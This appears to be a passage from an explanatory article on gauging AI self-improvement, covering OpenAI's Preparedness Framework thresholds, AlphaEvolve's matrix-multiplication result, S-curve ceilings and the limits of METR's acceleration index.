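OpenAI reportedly classified one of its models as High in AI self-improvement in November 2026. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its risk levels, defines a model as High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a strong mid-career research engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. The next level, Critical, requires fully automated AI research. One sign of that would be achieving a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months.

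If OpenAI still uses those definitions, a model rated High is a very useful assistant, comparable to Claude as METR describes it. The rating depends on how much the model helps people at a particular company, compared with how they worked in a particular year. A model could meet that standard without being able to choose a research question. A laboratory full of such assistants might work much faster or only a little faster, depending on what else slows its work.

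### Distance from the best

AlphaEvolve also produced a result in pure mathematics that shows how much more it takes to prove a method optimal than to find a better one. The schoolbook method for multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices uses 8 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that uses 7, and mathematicians soon proved that no method of this kind can use fewer. Two 4-by-4 matrices can be multiplied with 49 multiplications by applying Strassen's method twice. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 for matrices of complex numbers.

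Nobody has proved that 48 is the minimum. AlphaEvolve's evaluator could confirm that the method is correct and count its multiplications, but no number of tests could rule out a method with 47. That would take a proof about every possible method.

Nobody knows the limit for the training-code task either. A model that makes the code run 52 times as fast as the original is close to the best possible result if the limit is 60 times, but far from it if the limit is 5,000 times.

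The pace of improvement doesn't show where the limit is. Suppose two systems start at a capability of 1 and at first roughly double each year. Each follows an S-shaped curve, which rises faster and faster until halfway to its ceiling and then levels off. One has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other 1,000,000. After five years the first has reached 31.0 and the second 32.0. This difference of about 3 per cent is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of METR's figures, although the second system will eventually be a thousand times as capable as the first.

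On a curve like this, accelerating growth suggests that the ceiling is some way off, so Anthropic's acceleration is, if anything, evidence that its models are not yet close to their limit. A later slowdown wouldn't show that the models had become optimal, because improvement can also stall well short of the best design.

The AECI mainly measures tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR lists this as a reason it may have overestimated the acceleration, but also says that growth in the index has sometimes understated the practical effect of new models. A model might answer every question on such tests correctly and still choose research questions badly. When the tests become too easy, developers can add harder ones so that the index can keep rising, but someone first has to devise them and work out how to mark them.
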